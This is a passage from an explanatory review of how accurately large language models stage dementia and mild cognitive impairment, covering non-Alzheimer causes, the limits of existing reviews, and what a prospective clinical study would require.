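Language models may give better answers in English than in Chinese. One study in the review by Adiniaev and colleagues tested ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and Kimi, a Chinese model, on 72 questions about mild cognitive impairment in both languages. Raters found the English answers more accurate, clearer and more specific. But each language had its own five raters, so the Chinese-language raters may have been stricter. The questions were also about treatment and advice, not staging patients.

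### Dementia that isn't Alzheimer's disease

Research datasets with three labels usually leave out people whose dementia has another main cause. A memory clinic sees them every week, and their test scores can be misleading in different ways:

| Cause | Common early signs | How a score can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Vascular disease | Slow thinking and poor planning | The MMSE hardly tests planning |
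| Lewy body disease | Varying alertness, visual hallucinations | The score depends on the day |
| Frontotemporal dementia | Changes in behaviour or language | Memory and the MMSE can be normal |
| Depression | Low mood, poor concentration | The score may recover with treatment |

A 58-year-old accountant with frontotemporal dementia might lose her job for insulting clients, give her savings to a stranger, and still score 28 on the MMSE. A model that relied on the score would classify her as normal. If it considered her loss of independence, it could correctly answer "dementia", as long as the prompt offered that choice and not just "Alzheimer's disease".

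Offering that choice doesn't help with depression, because a depressed person may meet the definition of MCI for a few months and then recover. Data from a single visit can't show whether this will happen, although a model could flag a high depression score and suggest repeating the tests.

Hou and colleagues acknowledge that AD-CARE's results may not apply to these patients. They counted people as having Alzheimer's disease if doctors considered it the main cause of their dementia, even if they also had another brain disease, and did not divide MCI by cause. Miklitz and colleagues excluded people with other forms of dementia and people whose MCI probably had another cause, so someone had already made the hardest distinction, between Alzheimer's and other causes, before the model saw the reports.

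Identifying the cause is difficult even with brain scans. In the *Large language models for neurology* experiment with written scan reports, the two rarer conditions were frontotemporal dementia and primary progressive aphasia, which mainly affects language. GPT-4o scored 55.5%, well above the 25% expected from guessing but far too low to rely on. Speech isn't a reliable guide either. *Application of large language models in early screening of Alzheimer's disease* warns that depression, vascular disease, frontotemporal dementia and normal ageing can all change language in ways similar to Alzheimer's, while some people with early Alzheimer's still speak well.

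The cause matters most when a doctor is considering treatment. Lecanemab and donanemab, a similar drug, can cause swelling and bleeding in the brain. A person with Lewy body dementia and no amyloid would take that risk for no benefit. Doctors must confirm amyloid before prescribing either drug, which should catch the mistake. But the patient could still have an unnecessary lumbar puncture and get the right diagnosis months late.

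### Prospective studies and regulation

Nearly all the tests described so far used old records of patients whose diagnoses were already known. In a prospective study, researchers would run the model on new patients as they arrived at a clinic and record its answer before anyone knew the final diagnosis.

Adiniaev and colleagues found no study of this kind in their review of 11 studies. Three studies covered diagnosis, two covered treatment advice and eight covered education for patients and carers, with two studies counted twice. None tested a model as part of clinical work, and only two measured how often the models made things up. The studies came from five countries, none of them in sub-Saharan Africa, South America or South-East Asia. Adiniaev and colleagues conclude that current evidence does not support using language models for diagnosis, treatment choices or patient education in Alzheimer's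 disease or MCI without a clinician's oversight.

The conclusion applies to the systems tested, as Adiniaev and colleagues say, and many of those were older models. A newer model might be much more accurate on the same records, but its effects on doctors' decisions and on patients would still be unknown.

*Application of large language models in early screening of Alzheimer's disease*, a second review published in October 2026, used a broader definition of screening and found 25 studies. Of these, 24 were observational and one used simulated patients. Only seven used data from ordinary clinical care, and two considered bias. None systematically examined what regulators would require. The searches for both reviews ended in April 2026, so they may have missed later trials or approvals.

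One system intended for routine care looks for signs of cognitive problems in doctors' notes, so it can find only what a doctor has written down. Live Science's *Can AI detect cognitive decline better than a doctor?* reports that the system would run in the background of ordinary visits and show doctors the reasons for its findings, but that it is not yet in clinical use. In Mass General Brigham's announcement of the study, *Autonomous AI agents detect early signs of cognitive decline*, the researchers urge their field to be open about calibration problems.

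A prospective study of staging would need to be fairly large. To measure a recall of 65% for MCI to within 5 percentage points, researchers would need about 350 people with MCI. If a third of a clinic's new patients had MCI, they would need to enroll about 1,050 people, including those with depression, strokes and incomplete records. Doctors would have to make the reference diagnosis without seeing the model's answer. To find out whether the model helps, the researchers could then randomly assign doctors to work with or without it, and compare how many patients got the right diagnosis and how long diagnosis took.
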